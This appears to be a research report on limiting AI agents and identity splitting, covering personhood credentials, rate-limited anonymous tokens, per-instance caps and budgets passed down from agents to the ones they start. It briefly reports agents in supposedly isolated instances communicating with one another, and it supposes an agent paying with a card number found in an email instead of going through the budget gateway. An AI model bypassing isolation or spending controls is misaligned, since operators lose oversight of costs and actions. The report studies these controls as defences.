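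One careless agent also puts others at risk. Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's agent for up to $50, and Ben's agent gives positive feedback on a $50 purchase from a dishonest seller. Ana's agent can then pay that seller up to $50 through Ben's link, although it has no experience of the seller. If the seller cheats it, negative feedback reduces the capacity of both links, so Ana's agent sensibly trusts Ben's less, but only after it has lost the money.

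Dishonest buyers can also buy from honest sellers and complain falsely, which destroys the capacity of every link on the path. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of paths and by requiring an attacker to pay honest agents before it has any links into the honest part of the network. With paths of at most ten links, an attacker can destroy no more than $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them. In the tests, the average damage on the Ethereum network never exceeded $3.60 per dollar.

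That could still hurt a small market, because most of it may be connected through a few links. Removing the most important link cut off nearly 12% of connected pairs, and removing the top five cut off about 30%. Honest agents could protect themselves by building more links around those points, but they would have to extend more trust and could then lose more.

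## Credentials limited to one per person

AgentValve limits losses without finding out how many people are behind a market's agents. Another approach is to count the people, so that someone who registers a thousand agents still gets only one person's allowance. A service could do this by checking passports, but it would then know its users' names and could compare its records with those of other services.

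*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each person at most one. Nobody can use the credential to connect what its holder does on different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

The proposal relies on two things that AI systems could not do in 2024: pass as a human in person and break modern cryptography. An issuer can keep programs out by meeting applicants or by asking for a document that people have to collect in person. A break in the cryptography would be harder to contain, because an attacker might be able to forge any number of credentials.

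To find out whether someone has already enrolled, an issuer can check an identity document, preferably one that is hard to get twice, such as a passport. It can also scan part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the scan with those of earlier applicants. Some issuers instead let existing members vouch for newcomers, although a person with several separate circles of friends may be able to enrol through each circle.

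An issuer that checks passports can record which passport numbers it has seen without recording which credential each person received. But if someone loses the phone that holds their credential, the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel. If it issues a replacement anyway, the person may have two. Credentials that expire after a month limit this problem to a month, but honest holders have to renew them every month.

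### Counting uses without names

Suppose a website allows each person 100 requests a day, and Maya wants to use it.

1. Maya's phone creates a secret number and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and adds the key to its list, without learning the secret.
2. When she visits the website, her phone combines the secret, the website's name and the date, and puts them through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The result is a code.
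3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the code comes from a secret matching one of the keys on the issuer's list, but not which key. Without the proof, Maya could invent a new code for every request.
4. The website adds one to its count for that code and refuses further requests once the count reaches 100.

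Maya's code stays the same all day on this website, but she has a different one the next day and on every other website. Designers of electronic cash used similar codes to detect when someone spent the same digital coin twice.

If the phone leaves out the date, the code never changes, and the website can use it to ban Maya permanently. A splitter can easily replace a banned account, but not a credential that each person can get only once. If one of Maya's AI agents breaks the rules, the website can suspend Maya and therefore all her agents. But a permanent code also lets the website link everything she does there, even though it doesn't know her name.

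### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

With a daily code, the website can still see which of a day's requests came from the same person. Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) prevent this. Engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, drafted ARC for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. It is meant for Privacy Pass, a family of standards for anonymous tokens.

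Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, give each request its own tag:

tag = T/(m + i)

Here m is the holder's secret, i is the number of the request, starting at 0, and T is a value anyone can calculate from public information such as the website's name and the date. The division takes place in a mathematical system designed to make calculating m + i from the tag infeasible. The holder also proves, without revealing m or i, that m belongs to a valid credential and that i is below the limit. The website stores every tag and rejects duplicates.

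Suppose Maya has five agents that all use the website. Her phone can make tags with i from 0 to 99 and give 20 to each agent. If she starts another fifty agents, all 55 must share the same 100 tags. A tag with i = 100 would fail the proof. If she uses i = 12 twice, the two tags are identical, so the website rejects the second request, and the match reveals that both requests came from the same person. The next day T changes, and Maya can make 100 new tags.

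In the cost condition, n, the number of identities that count, therefore increases only when someone gets another credential, not when they run more agents. ARC limits each credential, so it limits each person only if nobody can get more than one.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests that the companies that run AI agents could vouch for their users. Requests from thousands of people may come from one company's computers, all running the same software, so a website that blocks an attacker may also block the company's other users. To avoid this, the company could make each user log in and give each a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour. It would have a reason to be strict, because the organisation that issues the tokens could stop trusting it. But a user with ten accounts would get ten allowances unless the company also asked for proof that each account belonged to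 a different person.

The cryptography seems fast enough to be practical. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.35 milliseconds to issue one ARC credential for 1,000 requests and 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single-use tokens of an older type. Checking each request took longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds compared with 0.057. A server would therefore spend nearly five times as long in total on a user who made all 1,000 requests, but less time on one who made only 100. Cloudflare tested a version without the proof that each request's number, i, is below the limit, so the later version is probably slower.

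A website can't cancel an ARC credential, so an attacker can use up the whole allowance even after the website has noticed the attack. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a related design, avoid this by giving each credential a hidden balance. *ACT Update* (Schlesinger, 2026) describes a scheme in which the holder proves that the balance covers a request and receives a new credential with the remainder. A website that suspects an attack can refuse to send the new credential. But the holder can make only one request at a time, so Maya's five agents would have to take turns. Cloudflare expects that managing agents will require features of both designs.

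In July 2026 the IETF's working group stopped developing ARC. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that the group could not find an attractive version that kept requests unlinkable against quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover m + i from each tag. Maya's tags for one day come from 100 consecutive values, so anyone with such a computer and saved copies of the website's records could group her tags and follow her activity. The draft by Yun and colleagues expired in September, and the group is now focusing on alternatives without this weakness.

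Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring credit tokens as a way to limit AI agents. Rescorla and Barnes, in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), propose a system for websites that want to accept automated visitors within limits. The paper's April version, which used ARC, acknowledges that a website can't keep a list of banned senders or audit one bot's behaviour if it doesn't know who sent each request. Anthropic and Ticketmaster found splitters by comparing accounts, and fully unlinkable requests would leave them with much less to compare.

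### Systems already in use

Apple has used Privacy Pass tokens since 2022 to let its customers skip some checks on websites. The tokens limit each user's requests, but they rely on Apple's hardware to show that a user is genuine. A person with ten devices can presumably get ten allowances, and people who can't afford an Apple device get none.

World ID comes closer to counting people because it recognises them by their irises, which they scan with a device called the Orb. Adler and colleagues report that World ID's operator, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and that a rival, Proof of Humanity, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Regulators in several places investigated how Worldcoin handled biometric data. Some governments restricted its data collection, and some later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues do not endorse World ID, but three of them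 worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed it.

The government of British Columbia already issues a credential similar to a personhood credential, and the EU has been developing digital identity wallets with privacy protections. An ordinary digital identity card, such as the one Estonians can use to sign contracts online, would not be enough because it is not meant to hide which person is signing.

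Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes PACT, a plan Mozilla is developing with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. It needs no special issuer because any website could vouch for a user who has something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. The user could exchange this endorsement for a credential on another site, which would learn only that one of the sites it trusts had vouched for them. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for the agent.

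Because a site can't tell who vouched for a visitor, it has to give all new visitors the same allowance, and in practice the weakest source it trusts limits the size of that allowance. If a site trusts both a $5 subscription and a forum where accounts cost 10 cents, a splitter will use the forum. One person could presumably also collect endorsements from several sources without the site knowing that they all belonged to the same person. Mozilla wants to measure the total abuse from each source, without identifying anyone, so that sites can drop the worst sources. PACT is still an early design, and Mozilla acknowledges that it needs rigorous security analysis.

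### Repeated tasks instead of enrolment

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) describes a scheme that requires no enrolment. Every identity must complete a short task in each time window, such as matching a distorted image, reading a random phrase aloud or following a moving target. Each task expires within seconds and counts for only one identity.

If a controller has m people available and each can complete at most τ tasks per window, then

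number of active identities ≤ m·τ

A controller therefore needs twice as much human effort to keep twice as many identities active, and must repeat that effort in every window, whereas an ordinary account may need verification only once. The bound still holds if the controller hires people, because m includes them.

The bound can still allow many false identities. If each identity has to complete one task an hour and a task takes ten seconds, one hired worker can keep 360 identities active. Requiring a task every 100 seconds would reduce this to ten, but few honest users would put up with that. The service could instead give everyone a task at the same moment, as with Douceur's simultaneous puzzles, but then all its users would have to be at a screen at once.

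The proof also assumes that programs almost never complete the tasks. To test this, Maleki and colleagues gave 20 tasks of each type to 30 people, and 100 of each type to several AI models that process images and text. They did not name the models.

| Task | People who succeeded | Average time | AI models that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted images | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% | 18.4 seconds |
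| Quick reasoning | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% | 22.1 seconds |
| Speaking or moving on request | 100% | 8.1 seconds | about 0% | not given |
| Following moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | about 0% | not given |

Two of these results contradict the assumption. At a 12% success rate, a controller with 10,000 identities and no people could keep about 1,200 of them active, although the formula gives zero. Requiring three image tasks in a row would reduce this to about 17, if success on one task did not affect the next, but about 22% of honest attempts would also fail.

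The test is also weak evidence of what AI systems can do at their best. Nobody had adapted the models to the tasks, and slow replies caused many of the failures, so faster models could close much of the gap. The scores near zero may partly reflect how the researchers connected the models to the tasks. AI systems could already imitate a human voice realistically in 2024, and a program that controls a mouse pointer can follow a moving target.

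Mozilla wrote in June 2026 that bots now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, faster and more reliably than people. The assumption is therefore doubtful for almost any task a person can do in a browser. Maleki and colleagues recommend replacing tasks as AI improves, but the bound holds only while at least one type of task still works. Frequent tasks would also make an AI agent much less useful, since its owner could not leave it to work overnight.

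### Renting and selling credentials

A personhood credential shows that somebody enrolled, but somebody else may be using it. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people prove their personhood to a service and then hand their accounts to bots. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA.

Ticket brokers could also pay people to use their credentials. Key Investment Group already offered strangers money to open accounts. For the Taylor Swift concert, it could have paid each person $100 to use their credential and still kept most of its gain on each account.

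Adler and colleagues reply that a limit of one credential per person makes people less willing to sell theirs. Someone who sells their only credential loses access to services, so they would probably charge much more for it than for a spare account. Issuers can also set credentials to expire, or check regularly that the original holder still has them.

This argument is strong for services that credential holders use themselves, but weaker for others. Maya's codes differ between services, so a ban from a ticket site would not affect her anywhere else. If she never goes to concerts, she loses nothing by letting a broker use her credential on that site. The separate codes protect honest holders' privacy, but they also limit how severely anyone can punish a holder for renting out a credential.

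Even if a splitter could rent credentials, bans would be harder to recover from. If each credential rented for $10 a month, an invented figure, the 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's 45-day campaign would have cost about $375,000, or 1.3 cents per exchange, which a large company could easily afford. But after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts, Alibaba would have had to replace them by finding another 5,000 people whom Anthropic had never banned. Recruiting them would take time, and some of them might tell Anthropic.

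### Several credentials per person

If a website allows 100 requests a day per credential and accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can get a credential from each and make 300 requests a day. The website can't tell that the three credentials belong to the same person. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this, but anyone who distrusted that issuer or was rejected by it would have no alternative.

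Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers because a person who splits activity gains much less from three credentials than from a hundred. That seems right for a limit on downloads, where the total remains fairly small. The argument is weaker for a vote, where a person with three credentials would count three times.

A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether someone has already used it, but they would need to do so without revealing who their members are.

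### Exclusion and the power of issuers

According to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If services required a credential based on such documents, these people would lose access. Refugees and people who move between countries may also find it hard to keep a credential valid.

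A service can also admit people who lack the credential. Under Mozilla's plan, a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as visitors do now. But people splitting their activity across identities could do the same, so the service would probably have to set lower limits for anyone who gets in this way. People without documents would then be able to do less than everyone else.

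Issuers would also gain considerable power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer could choose which services may accept its credentials. An issuer might create false credentials for its own use, which services could not tell from real ones. Independent auditors could look for this, for example by comparing the number of credentials with the number of people enrolled. Accepting credentials from several issuers makes it harder for any one of them to exclude people, but any of them could create false credentials.

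### Organisations with many staff

Only human beings can hold personhood credentials, so a company can't have its own. Suppose a company with 200 employees uses AI agents on a website that allows 100 requests a day per person. If all the employees lend their credentials to the agents, the company can make 20,000 requests a day. A company with three employees and the same amount of work can make only 300.

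The website's operator may regard the 20,000 requests as fair use by 200 people or as splitting by one controller. Either way, the operator can't apply an aggregation rule, because the credentials hide that the people are working together. The seven members of the Hunt family who traded soybeans were all real people, and each could have held a valid credential, so limiting them to one each would not have stopped them from exceeding their joint limit.

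Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some services will need to know exactly who an agent is acting for. Mozilla's plan would let a company vouch for its own agents, but websites would not see which company it was. An ordinary business account is probably simpler, because the company identifies itself and the website can apply one limit to everything the company's employees and agents do.

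## Limits on each copy of an AI agent

A company that openly runs a thousand AI agents has nothing to hide, because they can all use its own business account. If a rule limits each agent instance separately, the company gets a thousand allowances without inventing a single customer. When each of N instances may take r actions an hour, the most they can do together is

N·r actions an hour

Suppose an online shop replaces its refund clerks with AI agents. A clerk could approve about 12 refunds an hour, so the shop limits each instance to 12. Together, 20 instances can approve up to 240 an hour, about as many as 20 clerks could. Before Christmas, the shop increases the number of instances to 2,000, which raises the maximum to 24,000 an hour even though each instance is still limited to a clerk's pace.

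A limit like this works for people partly because hiring is slow. The shop would need months to recruit 2,000 clerks, but it can start another instance in seconds and pays only for the computing, so k in the cost condition is close to zero. The term p·F is also close to zero because the shop is breaking no rule. The shop could keep the total at 240 by lowering each instance's cap to 240/N. With 2,000 instances, each could approve about one refund every eight hours, and the cap would have to change whenever N did.

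Replacing an instance also gets around a cap on what it may do in its lifetime. If each instance must stop after 100 refunds, the shop can start a new one whose count is zero.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running at once found the solution in about 88 hours. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of non-stop work by one agent. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. The true total may be somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem during the effort and some probably started late.

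The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about three per agent per hour. A cap of ten messages an hour would have seemed strict for an office worker, but the average agent would have stayed well below it. Together the agents sent about 31,000 messages an hour. At ten seconds per message, about 85 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. A cap that applies only to each agent therefore does not ensure that people have time to catch mistakes.

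### Copies that fail together

Large numbers of instances would matter less if their mistakes were independent. Suppose the shop has 1,000 instances, each with a 1% chance of misreading a new refund policy. If the mistakes are independent, about ten instances misread it and approve up to 120 bad refunds an hour in total. If the mistakes all have the same cause, there is a 99% chance that no instance misreads it and a 1% chance that all of them do, approving up to 12,000 bad refunds an hour. The average is 120 in both cases, but the worst hour is far more expensive when the mistakes have a common cause.

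Copies of an agent usually run the same model with the same instructions, so when several copies behave the same way, a common cause is likely. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had only a few possible answers. But the study compared different models, and copies of one model would probably agree more often.

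Mistakes can also spread from one agent to another, even when the agents are built on different models. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called the AI Village, in which agents built on several companies' models shared files and a group chat. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

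Keeping instances apart may not prevent such problems, because the separation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. The agents were not trying to avoid a cap, but the finding does mean that an operator should not set a cap per instance on the assumption that each instance will act alone.

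### Which unit the AI companies count

Companies that sell access to AI models mostly avoid the N·r problem because they set their limits per customer. OpenAI sets them by organisation and project, and Anthropic by organisation. A customer can also divide its organisation into workspaces, for example one for each team, and set lower limits for them.

| Limit | Counted separately for each |
|---|---|
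| OpenAI: requests and tokens | Organisation and project |
| OpenAI: adding files to a vector store (a searchable collection of documents) | Vector store |
| Anthropic: requests and tokens | Organisation, with optional workspace limits |
| Anthropic: creating managed agents | Organisation |
| Claude Platform on AWS: starting limits, May 2026 | Workspace |

A program identifies itself to these services with an API key, a secret code that belongs to an organisation. Creating more keys, or running more agents with the same key, therefore does not raise the organisation's limit. For example, if an organisation may send 40,000 input tokens a minute and gives two workspaces 30,000 each, Anthropic still stops the organisation at 40,000, although the workspace limits add up to 60,000.

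The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens. Anthropic's highest standard tier limits an organisation to 2 million output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, however many agents it runs. At that rate, 130 billion tokens would take 45 days. The tier also caps spending at $200,000 a month. At the list price of $20 per million output tokens, 130 billion would cost $2.6 million, so a customer would need 13 months to stay under the cap. OpenAI did not face a customer's limits because it was using its own unreleased model. Large customers can also negotiate higher limits.

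Both companies also limit how fast a customer's usage can grow. Anthropic allows 300 requests a minute to create agents and related items on its managed service, so an organisation would need at least 33 minutes to create 10,000 agents. Once a customer sends OpenAI a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may reject requests if traffic grows faster. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. Neither rule caps the total number of agents, but each gives people some time to notice a program that is starting agents by mistake.

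Anthropic also limits splitting over time by using a "token bucket", an allowance that refills steadily rather than resetting at fixed times. A bucket for 100 requests an hour would hold up to 100 permissions and gain one every 36 seconds, so a program that used all 100 at 9:59 would have only three more by 10:01. If the count reset on the hour, the program could send another 100 at 10:01.

A customer could still try to open several organisations. Anthropic starts new organisations with lower limits and raises them as they build a record, partly to prevent fraud. This reduces c for each new identity, so an established customer gains little from a second organisation. But AWS, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, applied the starting limits to each workspace in May 2026, so a customer with five workspaces would presumably have had five allowances.

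### A budget that passes down

An organisation's limit may be far too high for a single job. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 without setting a budget. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived. If agents can also start other agents, a budget for each one isn't enough, because the number of agents can grow without anyone at the company deciding to add more.

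The solution is to take each new agent's allowance out of the allowance of the agent that started it. The software that runs the agents has to enforce this, because a model can ignore an instruction.

1. The operator gives the first agent a budget of B units, such as dollars or database changes.
2. Before an agent acts, the software checks whether its remaining budget covers the most the action could cost. If so, the software subtracts that amount. If not, it refuses the action.
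3. Before an agent starts another with a budget of b, the software checks that the agent has at least b left. It then moves b from the old agent to the new one in a single step.
4. If an action costs less than the maximum, the agent gets the difference back. If an agent finishes with some budget left, the remainder returns to the agent that started it.

Every new agent follows the same rules, so it can pass on only part of what it received. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the condition for each agent as

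its own use + the budgets of the agents it starts ≤ its own budget

An agent that starts no others can't use more than its budget. An agent that starts others also stays within its budget if they all stay within theirs. Repeating this step up to the first agent shows that the total can't exceed B, however many agents there are.

For example, a coordinating agent has a budget of 1,000 database changes. It starts four agents with 200 each and keeps 200. One of the four then starts ten helpers with 15 each and keeps 50. There are now 15 agents, and their budgets are

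200 + (3 × 200) + 50 + (10 × 15) = 1,000

If that agent tries to start thirty helpers instead of ten, the software blocks the fourteenth because the first thirteen have used 195 of the agent's 200 units. Under a cap of 200 changes per instance, the 15 agents could have made 3,000 changes, and each additional helper would have added another 200.

In several recent systems for running agents, an agent must give part of its own budget to any agent it starts. In *L3M* (2026), an agent lends "fuel" to the agents it starts and gets it back when they finish. *Concordat* (2026) also prevents an agent with a limited budget from starting one with an unlimited budget. An early version of its software accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could give a new one −50 and raise its own budget to 150. The two budgets still added up to 100, but the first agent could spend all 150 while the new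 one did nothing.

Passing budgets down also helps if the supervising agent stops unexpectedly. Reid and colleagues warn that the agents it started may keep running. If they do, each can use only what remains of its own budget.

These rules were not yet common in January 2026, when Ye and Tan compared eight popular toolkits for building agents. All eight let developers limit an agent's running time and number of steps, but none passed an agent's budget limits down to the agents it created.

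### When a reply gets lost

Returning unused budget can lead to overspending when agents run on several computers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments. A coordinator gives agents A and B an allowance of one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as failed and returns its allowance to the coordinator. B gets that allowance and pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

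Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep A's unit in quarantine until the payment service confirms what happened. The software tracks every unit through six possible states, whose total never changes:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

In the example, one unit is spent and one is quarantined, so B has nothing left to spend. If nobody can find out whether A's payment went through, the software treats the quarantined unit as lost. An honest operator may therefore lose part of its budget to a payment that never took place. That loss seems reasonable for payments, but it would be excessive for something harmless, such as looking up a web page.

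A similar error can occur when two agents pass work to the same helper. If both refer to the same $50, the helper has $50 to spend, not $100. The software must therefore track each unit of the budget instead of just adding up the amounts that agents report.

Zhu and Wang proved that their method prevents spending from exceeding the budget despite crashes, lost messages and repeated requests, provided every payment goes through a gateway that enforces the budget. An agent that finds a company card number in an old email could pay without using the gateway. Zhu and Wang also tested the method by simulating crashes in a small system with two programs. This is good evidence that the design works, but it doesn't show much about how the method would perform in a large company.

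### One ledger for a whole job

Dividing a budget among agents in advance can leave one agent idle while another has units it doesn't need. *FactGate* (2026), a system that limits how much data agents can see, avoids this by keeping one ledger for each job. All the agents on a job draw on the same total, so starting more of them doesn't increase the allowance. If two agents request the same fact, it counts only once.

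The disadvantage is that every agent needs access to the ledger. If the connection fails when one unit is left, two agents that can't reach each other might both spend it. Zhu and Wang show that no method can let both agents keep spending from a shared remainder without risking an overspend. Agents with their own budgets can keep working while the connection is down.

Under either method, the limit covers only one job. *FactGate*'s guarantee "stops at the root", meaning the first agent. An operator that starts ten jobs, each limited to 1,000 changes, can make 10,000 changes, which is N·r again with N as the number of jobs. L3M allows only a person, not an agent, to create a new first budget. But if the operator wants to exceed a limit, someone else has to count across all its jobs.

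### Operators made up of several companies

A business could respond to a limit on each operator by running its agents through several companies. Lawmakers have already dealt with this problem when deciding which technology companies are large enough to have special duties.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through other companies. For example, if one owner controls an AI laboratory with $50 million in revenue, a sales company with $300 million and a cloud company with $200 million, the laboratory counts as large because their combined revenue is $550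 million.

The law also prevents developers from staying under its threshold by splitting a model's training over time. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later modifications. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 calculations at first and another 3 × 10^25 to improve the model, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold. This clause does not mention affiliates, so it is less clear whether the calculations are added together if one company trains the model and a sister company improves it.

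The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run very large online services. It treats companies under common control as one, so dividing revenue among subsidiaries makes no difference. But one of its thresholds, 45 million monthly users in the EU, applies to each service. A company with 60 million users on a messaging service might therefore divide it into two apps with 30 million each.

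The act forbids companies to divide a service by contractual, commercial or technical means to avoid the thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper, so the company gains nothing from the division. This is a stronger deterrent than a fine, which a rich company might treat as a cost of doing business.

As with cash deposits, the purpose of the split matters, because a company may have good reasons to offer two apps. The Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of avoiding the thresholds. It probably has an easier task than a bank that suspects a depositor, since a large company can hardly divide a service without leaving plans, budgets and emails about why.

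Neither law limits how much a company's agents may do, but a limit on operators could use the same two clauses. One would count the agents of all affiliated companies together, and the other would ignore any division meant to avoid the limit. Like the rule for futures traders, such a limit would work only if the enforcer could find out who controls each company.

### Limits on the shared resource

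The owner of a database can avoid these questions with a shared-resource cap. If the database accepts at most R changes an hour in total, then

total changes an hour ≤ the smaller of N·r and R

If each agent is limited to 12 changes an hour (r) and all agents together are limited to 1,000 (R), 20 agents can make up to 240 changes an hour and 2,000 agents can make up to 1,000. The owner can set R based on how many changes its staff could check or reverse.

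After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges introduced a similar measure, market-wide halts that stop trading for everyone when prices fall too far. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index led to a 15-minute halt. These halts depend on prices rather than the number of trades, but they also work without identifying the sellers, so a seller with fifty accounts has to stop along with everyone else.

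One user can still use up the entire cap on a shared resource. If the cap is 1,000 changes an hour and a faulty program makes them all in the first six minutes, everyone else has to wait 54 minutes. Someone could also do this deliberately to keep others out of the database.

The owner can share the capacity more fairly by dividing it equally among users and giving whatever some don't need to the others. Suppose the capacity is 1,000 changes an hour, and Ana's company wants 100, Ben's wants 300 and Carl's wants 2,000. An equal share is about 333, so Ana's company takes 100, Ben's takes 300 and Carl's gets the remaining 600. But if Carl's company registers under nine names, the capacity is split among eleven users. Ana's and Ben's companies then get about 91 each, and Carl's gets about 818.

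Fair sharing therefore depends on identities again. This is manageable when the users are companies with contracts, and an owner that doesn't know its users could ask for credentials limited to one per person. AgentValve's limits on trust would not help, because they don't divide a database's capacity. A mistake about who is who makes the sharing unfair, but the total still stays below the limit R.

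An operator may also be able to create more of the resource that a limit applies to. OpenAI's limit of 300 requests a minute for adding files applies to each vector store, so a customer with ten stores could presumably make 3,000 a minute, subject to OpenAI's other limits. A limit works best on something an operator can't easily multiply. The refund agents might use several databases, but if all refunds come out of one bank account, the shop can limit payments from that account.

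### Containing one faulty copy

A cap on each instance is still useful when only one copy goes wrong. If the two agents in Ye and Tan's example ran up the whole $47,000 bill, each cost about $2,100 a day over the eleven days. A cap of $50 a day for each agent would have limited the total to $1,100, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

The cap can also help someone notice when one instance behaves differently from the others. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every instance its own identifier, linked to a named person who is responsible for that instance. If one refund agent keeps reaching its cap while the others approve four or five refunds an hour, that person knows which instance to examine. The software can also check the cap without contacting any other agent or a central ledger, so the cap still works when a connection fails.

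This works only if restarting an instance doesn't reset its count and a faulty instance can't start others with fresh allowances. The second condition is another reason to make budgets pass down from an instance to those it starts. A refund agent that approves every request can then approve at most 12 an hour, and the shop can stop it and investigate while the other 1,999 keep running.
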